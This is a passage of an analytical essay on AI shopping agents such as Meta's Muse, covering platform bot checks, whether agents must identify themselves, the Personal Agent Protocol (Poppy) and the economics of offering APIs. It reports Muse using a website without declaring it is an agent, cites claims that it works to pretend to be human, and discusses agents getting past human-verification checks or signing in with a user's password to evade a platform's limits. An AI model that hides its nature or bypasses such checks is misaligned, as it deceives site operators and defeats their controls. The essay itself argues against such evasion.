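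Walmart is one of Meta's partners, but Muse has been stopped by checks on Walmart's site that ask visitors to confirm they are human. Walmart said it didn't design the checks to block the agent. *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) lists mistaking agents for scrapers as a separate cause from deliberate blocking. Mistaken and deliberate blocks can look the same to the user, and it isn't clear which explains the new blocks that users reported at Cars.com and Amtrak. *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (24matins, 2026) describes agents being blocked at the last moment of a purchase or booking, when the user may think the job is nearly done.

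### Loosemore's test

Tom Loosemore runs WhenIsBins, a small service that gives collection dates for household rubbish in Britain through a website, an API and an MCP server. He built it partly to learn how agents behave. *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?* (Loosemore, 2026) describes how he asked a friend in the United States to have Muse look up the dates for the friend's brother in Britain. Muse used the website, moved through it as a person would and didn't declare that it was an agent.

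The test was a single attempt at an easy task. Loosemore couldn't repeat it personally because Muse wasn't available in Britain, and doesn't say whether Muse had found the API before it opened the page. The test is good evidence that Muse can visit a site without disclosing what it is, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether Meta intended it.

Loosemore relied on other people's reporting for the more serious claim, that Muse goes out of its way to hide, and added that if it was true, it was "not ideal". Four days later, *APIs so good, AI Agents prefer them* (Loosemore, 2026) stated as fact that Muse "works pretty hard to pretend it's a human", supported only by a link to the first post. Neither post includes a reply from Meta.

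WhenIsBins welcomes agents on its pages, so Muse had permission to be there, and the brother presumably got the right dates. Muse's choice of the website would still be wrong under a rule of always preferring APIs. But the only thing Muse failed to do was identify itself, which it could have done on the website as well as through the API.

Loosemore is now trying to reward agents that do. An agent can report a missed bin collection to the council, but only through the API, where Loosemore can require a digital signature.

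### Whether an agent must identify itself

A group of large banks has published principles for shopping through agents. The first is that everyone involved should know "when an AI agent is helping to make or facilitate a transaction", and for whom. The banks can't impose this on agents' developers, though Amazon's terms and Europe's payment rules contain similar requirements.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity showed that a platform can easily block an agent that identifies itself but has no chance to refuse one that doesn't. Each developer also has a reason not to identify its agent, whatever its competitors do, because users will prefer the agent that gets through.

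Checks meant to stop agents also inconvenience people who don't use agents. Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day and 1% are by undisclosed agents. A check that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly challenges 2% of the people would stop 9,000 agents and bother 19,800 people. If a stricter check caught 97% of the agents but challenged 5% of the people, it would stop only 700 more agents and bother another 29,700 people. Agents that identified themselves would spare people most of these challenges, because the shop wouldn't have to guess which visitors were agents.

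Some of the tools for this already exist. Anyone can copy a user-agent string, but Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests cryptographically so that a site can check who sent them. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes anonymous tokens for the people behind agents. A site that knows someone from their purchases can issue a token, which the person's agent can show to another site as evidence that a real customer sent the agent. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in becoming the company that tells good agents from bad ones.

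Sites also need to tell an agent's users apart. If one of an agent's thousands of users commits fraud, a site that can identify only the agent has to block everyone or no one. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports on a remedy called a Hashed User ID. A hash is a code calculated from other data, which is hard to recover from the code. A site can use the ID to act against one account without affecting the agent's other users.

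These tools would help with accidents like Walmart's, but they wouldn't persuade Amazon to admit Muse, and Amazon could use a signature to block it more accurately. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which a site lists what agents may do there. The paper suggests that many agents would comply if they could, and that sites could then aim their blocking at those that break the rules. It acknowledges that some sites won't want this arrangement. Meta and several other companies, including Walmart, have started work on a shared standard for permitted agents.

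There are good arguments against making every agent identify itself everywhere. A blind person who uses an agent to read web pages may not want every site to know. A shop might charge agents more. Researchers who check whether platforms treat people fairly sometimes need to look like ordinary visitors.

These arguments are strongest when an agent only reads public pages. They are much weaker when it signs in, buys something or moves money, because the platform then needs to know who is at fault if something goes wrong. An agent should identify itself before doing any of these things, and wherever the platform's terms require it. It should never claim to be human when a site asks. Failing to identify itself when a site hasn't asked is a lesser fault, and the only one Loosemore's test found.

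### Whether blocking an agent blocks a customer

Meta's claim is partly true. Some people will give up on a purchase if their agent can't make it, and others will buy elsewhere. But Amazon blocked Muse without closing Muse users' accounts, so they can still open the site and buy the toaster themselves. A shop's losses depend on how many of them do that.

Suppose a shop makes $4 on an order, plus $2 from advertisements and extra purchases if the customer visits in person. If it admits agents, it makes $4 each time. If it blocks them, it makes $6 from each customer who comes back in person and nothing from the rest, so blocking earns more if over two thirds come back. A shop with no income from advertisements or extras can't gain by blocking, even if every customer returns. This calculation leaves out fraud and any fear that customers will get used to shopping through Meta, but it may help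 explain why Amazon and Shopify's merchants want different things. Amazon earns plenty from advertising and its customers are used to coming back, while a small shop that few people remember has neither advantage.

The claim that blocking an agent means blocking its user doesn't fit every platform. Someone who asks an agent for a good restaurant may never have planned to visit Yelp, and wouldn't have paid Yelp anyway. A bank customer whose agent is blocked can still sign in to check a balance. The claim is most persuasive for people whose disability makes a website hard to use. If an agent is their only practical way to buy a train ticket, blocking it comes close to blocking them.

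Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta expects to profit from Muse by "taking a small fee from transactions". A shop that admits Muse is therefore dealing with both a customer and a company that wants a share of the sale, and it may reasonably want a say in the terms.

### What an agent should do when a site refuses it

An agent should stop when a site deliberately blocks it, just as it should when a connector returns a refusal. A check for whether the visitor is human is harder to interpret, because the site may intend it to stop agents or may be blocking them by accident.

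The agent shouldn't try to pass the check itself, since that would tell the site that a person is there. It can ask the user to complete the check instead, since Muse's users can type into its browser, and then carry on. This seems acceptable at Walmart, which works with Meta and says its checks aren't aimed at Muse. On Amazon, the user would be helping Muse past a block Amazon put up on purpose and risking their own account.

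Muse may see nearly the same screen in both cases, but Meta knows which companies have refused it. Meta could give Muse a list of their sites so Muse could warn users before starting a task instead of failing halfway through. Amazon made a similar request when it told Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant.

The agent should then tell the user which site refused it, whether the refusal looks deliberate and how far it got. If it stopped at checkout, it should say whether the order went through and whether anything is still in the basket. If it looked up the price somewhere else, it should say so, because that price may be out of date. A link to the right page lets the user finish by hand. In *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work*, Owen (2026) similarly advises users to check that the sites in a task allow agents and to do the refused steps themselves.

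The agent can also look for another permitted route. JPMorgan blocks password sharing, but an agent may still be able to read a balance through the bank's API if its maker has an agreement that covers it. A shopper who wants a toaster may be happy to buy it from a shop that accepts agents. But if Meta would earn a fee from that shop and nothing from Amazon, Muse should say so when it suggests the shop, and it should still give the Amazon link.

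## The Personal Agent Protocol and the incentive to offer agents an interface

By October 2026, platforms had many ways to block agents but few ways to give them limited access. Walmart's bot checks stopped Muse even though Meta and Walmart were partners. On 6 October, Meta and Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for businesses, announced the Personal Agent Protocol ("Poppy"), an open standard for how personal agents get access to a company and what they may do there.

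The project's website, Personal Agent Protocol, says that today either a company blocks an agent or the agent signs in as the customer and can do anything the customer can. Poppy adds levels of access in between. In the website's example, a company lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations only after the customer has signed in, and takes a booking only with the customer's approval.

### One visit from start to finish

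Suppose the shop that sold the wrong shoes supports Poppy, and the shopper asks an agent to return them. The agent first requests a file from a fixed address on the shop's website, /.well-known/poppy.json. The file lists the shop's name and domain, the permissions an agent can ask for, and the interfaces the shop offers. These can include the shop's own agent and the shop's APIs, described using MCP or OpenAPI, a common format for documenting APIs.

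The file also names the server that handles sign-ins. The agent checks that this server lists the shop's domain among those it serves. Without that check, a fake shop could publish a file that points agents to a real shop's sign-in server.

Next, the agent opens a session as a guest. According to Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, the agent can then check whether the right size is in stock or ask about the returns policy before the shop knows who the customer is.

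To return the shoes, the agent needs access to the shopper's account. The shopper signs in on the shop's own page through OAuth. A shop can also let the agent sign in with the shopper's email and password. This is closer to the password sharing that banks object to, but the shop has agreed to it and can allow fewer permissions when an agent signs in this way.

The shopper then decides what the agent may do. The first draft had only two permissions, one for viewing the account and one for making changes, but by version 1.0 a company could define its own. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces part of the specification's sample file. The excerpt has one permission for seeing orders and returns, another for exchanging or returning items and changing bookings, and a third for saved addresses. The file labels the second as allowing irreversible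 changes, so a careful agent could ask the shopper before using it. But that permission isn't limited to one order, so a shopper who wants to return one pair of shoes must also let the agent return or exchange anything else they have bought there.

The shopper's agent keeps the same session whichever interface it uses. It presents a short-lived token when it calls the API or talks to the shop's own agent. On web pages, its browser proves which session it belongs to, and the shop sets a cookie to recognise the shopper and apply the same permissions on every page. The agent keeps its access until the shopper or the shop revokes it.

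A single session saves the shopper from starting again when the agent moves from a conversation to a web page. It also gives the shop more information, and the project's website advertises it to companies as a way to understand customers' behaviour across channels. If the agent asks about cheaper shoes as a guest and the shopper then signs in, the shop can link the question to the account. Tracking someone from one company to another should be harder with the developer kits that Charles (2026) announced on behalf of the company Datalayer in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*, because the agent gives each company a different ID for the same person.

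### A web page as a sanctioned route

Under Poppy, the company decides whether agents use its website, its APIs or its own agent. A shop without an API can therefore publish the file and offer only its website. An agent that clicks through a return there is still using GUI automation, with its extra steps and cost, but it has the shop's express permission. The sample file for version 1.0 includes a scope that lets the agent "use the website signed in".

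An agent following the strict rule would refuse to use that page because it isn't an API, even though the shop had invited the agent to use it. The shopper would get a link instead of a completed return, and the refusal wouldn't make anyone safer or show anyone more respect. This is the clearest case against treating "official" and "API" as the same thing.

Offering a page in this way takes more work than publishing a file. A shop's website may check only that a customer is signed in. If the shopper has granted the agent read-only access, the website also has to stop it from changing an order, for example by rejecting the request that the return button sends when it comes from a read-only session.

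The limits also apply only to agents that enter through Poppy. An agent that has the shopper's password could ignore the file and get full access through the ordinary login page. Poppy gives honest agents a better way in, but a platform still has to detect agents that bypass it.

An agent learns very little from a missing Poppy file. Few companies had heard of the protocol in its first weeks, so the agent can't reasonably treat the file's absence as a ban or an invitation. It has to rely on the site's terms of service and whatever else it can find out.

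### From the announcement to version 1.0

Sierra and Meta announced Poppy with partners including Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and the housing and mortgage company Rocket, but had not yet published a specification. Draft 0.1 of the specification followed on 9 October under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and adapt it. Sierra named 35 more "design partners" the same day, including OpenAI, Visa and Cloudflare. Two days later, poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, noted that the announcements didn't name Anthropic, Google or Amazon. The draft left out payments, push notifications and finer permissions.

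Lane (2026), in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, counts four drafts in a month. Sierra announced version 1.0 on 13 November, though the protocol's change log dates it to the 14th. According to Park, the new version made it easier for companies to adopt Poppy in stages and gave them more ways to guide agents and collect feedback. It also let industries add extensions without changing the core. Push notifications, signed approvals and payments tied to an approval were still listed as future work.

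By then Sierra counted more than 100 design partners, but it named only three companies as putting Poppy into practice. Mercury, a financial technology company, lets agents check balances, review transactions and request transfers. It sends a transfer only if the request passes the account's approval policy. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and find a booking by its reference and the passenger's surname, but they can't yet complete a purchase within the conversation. Park points out that the third company, the lender Synchrony, was still exploring what it might offer.

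Even two working examples are informative, because they cover the kinds of task that JPMorgan and Delta wouldn't let outside agents do that autumn. Mercury's approval policy suggests that a bank can let an agent request a payment without letting it approve the payment.

### What the first files contained

Sierra said that every Shopify store now publishes a Poppy file without any work by the merchant. Park checked three Shopify stores on 17 November and found a file at each, which supports the claim, though the sample is small. Those three files and Mercury's followed draft 0.4, which is incompatible with version 1.0 under the specification, so an agent built only for 1.0 couldn't have used any of the four.

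This may have been a brief delay, since the check came four days after the announcement and Shopify could presumably update its stores' files centrally. That week, it was roughly true that all Shopify stores supported Poppy and that version 1.0 was out, but this did not guarantee a working connection. An agent could get around the problem by supporting both versions.

Sierra also said that Muse now looks for a Poppy file first on every site it visits. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from Meta's partner in the project and nobody appears to have tested it independently. Loosemore's test, in which Muse used the WhenIsBins website without identifying itself, took place in September, before the protocol existed, so it doesn't contradict Sierra's claim. A site owner could easily test the claim now by checking the server's log to see whether Muse requests poppy.json before it opens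 a page.

Sierra's claim also doesn't cover what Muse does if it looks for the file and finds none, or if the company offers less access than the user wants. In the second case, Muse would have to either accept the company's limits or ignore them and sign in through the ordinary website.

Developers outside the project started building on the protocol early. Datalayer's kits, released on 12 October, covered both the agent's and the company's side of a visit and passed all 91 of Datalayer's test cases for draft 0.1. They also include an extension called Operations for actions with serious consequences. The company proposes an action, the person approves that exact version, and the company carries it out no more than once. If a shop changed the amount of a refund after the person approved it, for example, the approval wouldn't cover the new amount. This would help with the vague approvals and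 accidental repeats that arise with ordinary API calls. But signed approvals were still future work in version 1.0, so an agent can't expect every company to support anything like this.

### Poppy among the other standards

Several other groups are writing standards for agents, and some companies support more than one. Stripe and Shopify, for instance, joined Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) before becoming partners in Poppy, as Dina noted. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) treats the standards as layers that handle different parts of a visit. TAP can show a shop which agent is making a request. Poppy covers which customer sent the agent and what it may do. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) or the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) can then handle the purchase.

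| Standard | What it does | Main backers | Signs of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poppy | Handles sign-in, the customer's permission and the choice of route | Sierra and Meta | Files on Shopify stores and at Mercury |
| ACP | Handles checkout and payment inside an assistant | OpenAI and Stripe | Endorsements from more than 25 partners |
| UCP | Handles shopping from finding a product to after the sale | Google and Shopify | Endpoints for Shopify stores |
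| TAP | Proves which agent sent a request | Visa and Cloudflare | Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay have joined |
| WebMCP | Gives an agent in the browser tools for the page it is on | Google and Microsoft | A script on Shopify storefronts |
| Web Bot Auth | Lets an agent sign its web requests | Cloudflare, through a draft internet standard | Cloudflare can check the signatures |

Endorsements are weaker evidence than working endpoints. Stripe's *The three biggest agentic commerce trends from NRF 2026* lists Etsy, Coach and other retailers that have joined the company's suite of tools for selling through agents. But the 25 partners that endorsed ACP include PwC, a consultancy rather than a retailer.

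Shopify has gone further than most in offering agents an interface. Shopify's *agents.md.liquid* explains that every store gets a page for shopping agents by default, with the store's policies and the addresses of its UCP and MCP endpoints. Yeh's (2026) *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* reports that Shopify also helped write an extension that connects Poppy to UCP. Sixteen months earlier, Shopify had been telling bots that checkouts were for humans.

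WebMCP makes the distinction between an API and a page less clear. *Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP*, from nekuda's newsletter, reports that a Shopify script gives the browser the same ten tools on every page of a store. An agent shopping alongside the customer can call a search tool instead of working out which box to type in. The agent is on a web page built for people, in the customer's own browser, while using an interface that Shopify built for machines, so a rule that forced it to choose between the two would make little sense.

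The standards overlap, and poppy.md predicts that some will merge or fall out of use. The Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol, a close rival, launched on the same day as Poppy. Its creators, Decagon and Instinct, have since contributed it to Poppy's working group.

### When it pays to offer an API

Standards make an agent interface cheaper to build, but a company also needs a reason to want agents to use its service. That reason depends partly on what agents do when there is no API. A simple model with invented numbers can show how.

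Suppose a platform earns $0.70 from each agent visit through an API, after the cost of running it. If the agent uses the ordinary web page instead, the platform earns $0.50, because page loads cost more and it sells less advertising. If the platform blocks agents, 60% of the customers come back in person and are worth $1.20 each, and the rest never return. Blocking costs $0.05 for every agent visit, which pays for detection and covers the sales lost when the platform challenges real people by mistake. Blocking therefore earns

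0.60 × $1.20 − $0.05 = $0.67.

Under the conditional rule, the platform does best to offer an API, which can earn it $0.70, compared with $0.67 for blocking agents and $0.50 for tolerating them on its pages.

Under the strict rule, a platform that doesn't build an API shuts agents out without having to detect them, so it saves the $0.05 and earns $0.72. An API would bring in less, so the rule removes this platform's reason to build one, even though it was meant to encourage the use of APIs.

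The result depends heavily on how many customers return.

| Customers who return in person | API | Agents tolerated on the page | Agents blocked | No API, strict rule | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.70 | $0.50 | $0.55 | $0.60 | API under either rule |
| 60% | $0.70 | $0.50 | $0.67 | $0.72 | API only under the conditional rule |
| 70% | $0.70 | $0.50 | $0.79 | $0.84 | Shut agents out under either rule |

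With these numbers, the API is the best choice under the strict rule if fewer than 58.3% of customers return, and under the conditional rule if fewer than 62.5% do. The choice of rule changes the platform's decision only in the narrow range between those two points. For a platform like Amazon, whose customers are used to coming back, neither rule may be enough to make the API the best choice. The range widens as blocking gets more expensive. If blocking cost $0.20 per visit, the upper limit would rise to 75%.

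The model assumes that every agent follows the same rule, that the platform knows the rule, and that the share of customers who return stays fixed. That share would probably fall as more of the platform's competitors admitted agents. The model also leaves out fraud and the possibility that a platform would charge for its API, and the strict rule would make charging easier.

The assumption about the cost of blocking is the most questionable. If agents obeyed written bans, a platform could shut them out with one sentence in its terms of service. It would then earn close to $0.72 under the conditional rule too, and would have no more reason to build an API than under the strict rule. An agent that respects bans gives up some bargaining power, as a budgeting app does when it promises not to scrape. That loss seems worth accepting, since the alternative is to make agents so hard to keep out that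 platforms have to negotiate.

Even if agents obey whichever rule applies, the two rules differ for companies that never decide anything about agents, as many small ones never will. The conditional rule lets agents use these companies' pages unless something in their terms forbids it, while the strict rule keeps agents out by default. The strict rule can hurt these companies. If a small shop can't afford an API and only 30% of its customers would come back in person, it earns $0.36 per visit under the strict rule and $0.50 if agents can use its page.

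Poppy also lets such a shop offer a page that agents may use with the customer's permissions attached. If knowing who sent the agent raised the value of a page visit from $0.50 to $0.60, a shop without an API would earn more by admitting agents than by blocking them as long as fewer than 54% of customers returned, up from 46% at $0.50. If the shop's software provider publishes the file automatically, as Shopify does, the shop also avoids part of the setup cost.

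### Features that only the API has

Platforms can also make the API more attractive to agents and their users. Loosemore is trying this with the missed-bin reports on WhenIsBins, which agents can make only through the API. A notice at the bottom of the home page invites agents to ask their owners whether the council collected the bins. Loosemore can assume that no person is using the API, so requiring agents to identify themselves there inconveniences nobody.

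On most websites, an agent that identifies itself risks being blocked and gains nothing. WhenIsBins reverses this incentive, because an agent that identifies itself there can do more for its user than one pretending to be a person. Loosemore admits to having "no idea if it'll work", and being able to report a missed bin is a small reward. Nothing stops an agent from identifying itself for the API's extra features and pretending to be a person on the website for everything else.

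Large shops have more to offer. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes Agent Profiles, which Walmart planned to launch in November. Customers could choose one of three spending limits for an agent, the highest being $200, or insist on approving each purchase themselves. Their card details would stay hidden from the agent. A customer might well prefer an agent that supports these profiles to one that signs in with a password. Home Depot says it will offer access to agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, and it has been discussing with Meta how Muse should do this.

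A shop could also misuse extra features, for example by removing the returns button from its website and offering returns only through its API. This would encourage agents to identify themselves but leave people without an agent worse off. Loosemore's version mostly avoids this problem because it adds a service and leaves the collection dates available to everyone.

### Who might collect the toll

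An open standard can be free to use and still give some companies power over others. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, argues that the money "tends to settle at the points around the standard". Those points include control over how agents find companies, the default permissions and visibility into each session. Months before Poppy appeared, Sloan (2026), in *New protocols for AI*, quoted Tina He raising a related concern: "Who decides what gets included in the default spec?"

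Poppy's design partly addresses the worry about discovery. Each company publishes the file on its own domain, so nobody has to pay for a place in a central directory. But the file helps only once an agent visits the company's site. If a shopper asks Muse for a toaster without naming a shop, Meta's software chooses where to look, and no rule in Poppy stops it from favouring shops that pay.

Defaults matter because most customers will accept whatever the sign-in page recommends. If a shop's page suggests permission to both view and change orders, most agents will get both, including those whose users only wanted to track a parcel. The company that runs the sign-in page or supplies its software has most of the power over these defaults. For small merchants, that company may be Shopify.

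A shop sees what Muse does in that shop, while Meta, which makes Muse, may be able to see what users look for, reject and buy across all shops. Neely warns that this information could be used for targeted advertising and for charging different customers different prices. Meta promises, as company policy, to keep data on users' virtual machines out of its advertising systems, but the protocol does not require this.

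Sierra has interests here too, because it sells the kind of company agent that Poppy offers as one of its three routes. That route can still be useful, since some requests, such as a return outside the usual period, are easier to settle in conversation. But a standard written mainly by a seller of customer-service agents and the maker of a personal agent could fail to meet the needs of companies that want neither.

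Neely suggests that executives ask who governs the standard and whether the terms can change without notice. The Apache licence gives outsiders some protection, since anyone unhappy with Poppy can copy the specification and change it, but a copy would be of little use if Muse looked only for the original. The terms also changed quickly in the early weeks, with four drafts in a month and a break between 0.4 and 1.0. That is normal for a new standard, but a company that had built on 0.4 would have had to redo the work.

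It is also unclear who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Poppy can record that a customer gave an agent permission to change orders. That record would help a shop show that the agent was allowed to act, but it wouldn't settle whether the customer, the shop or the agent's maker should pay to return the wrong shoes.

The agent's maker could charge platforms most directly by taking a fee on each sale. In a survey reported by PYMNTS, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales through agents, and Meta has said it plans to take a small fee from Muse's transactions. In the model with 60% of customers returning, offering the API earns the platform only $0.03 more per visit than blocking the agent. If the agent's maker took more than $0.03 per visit, the platform would do better to block it.
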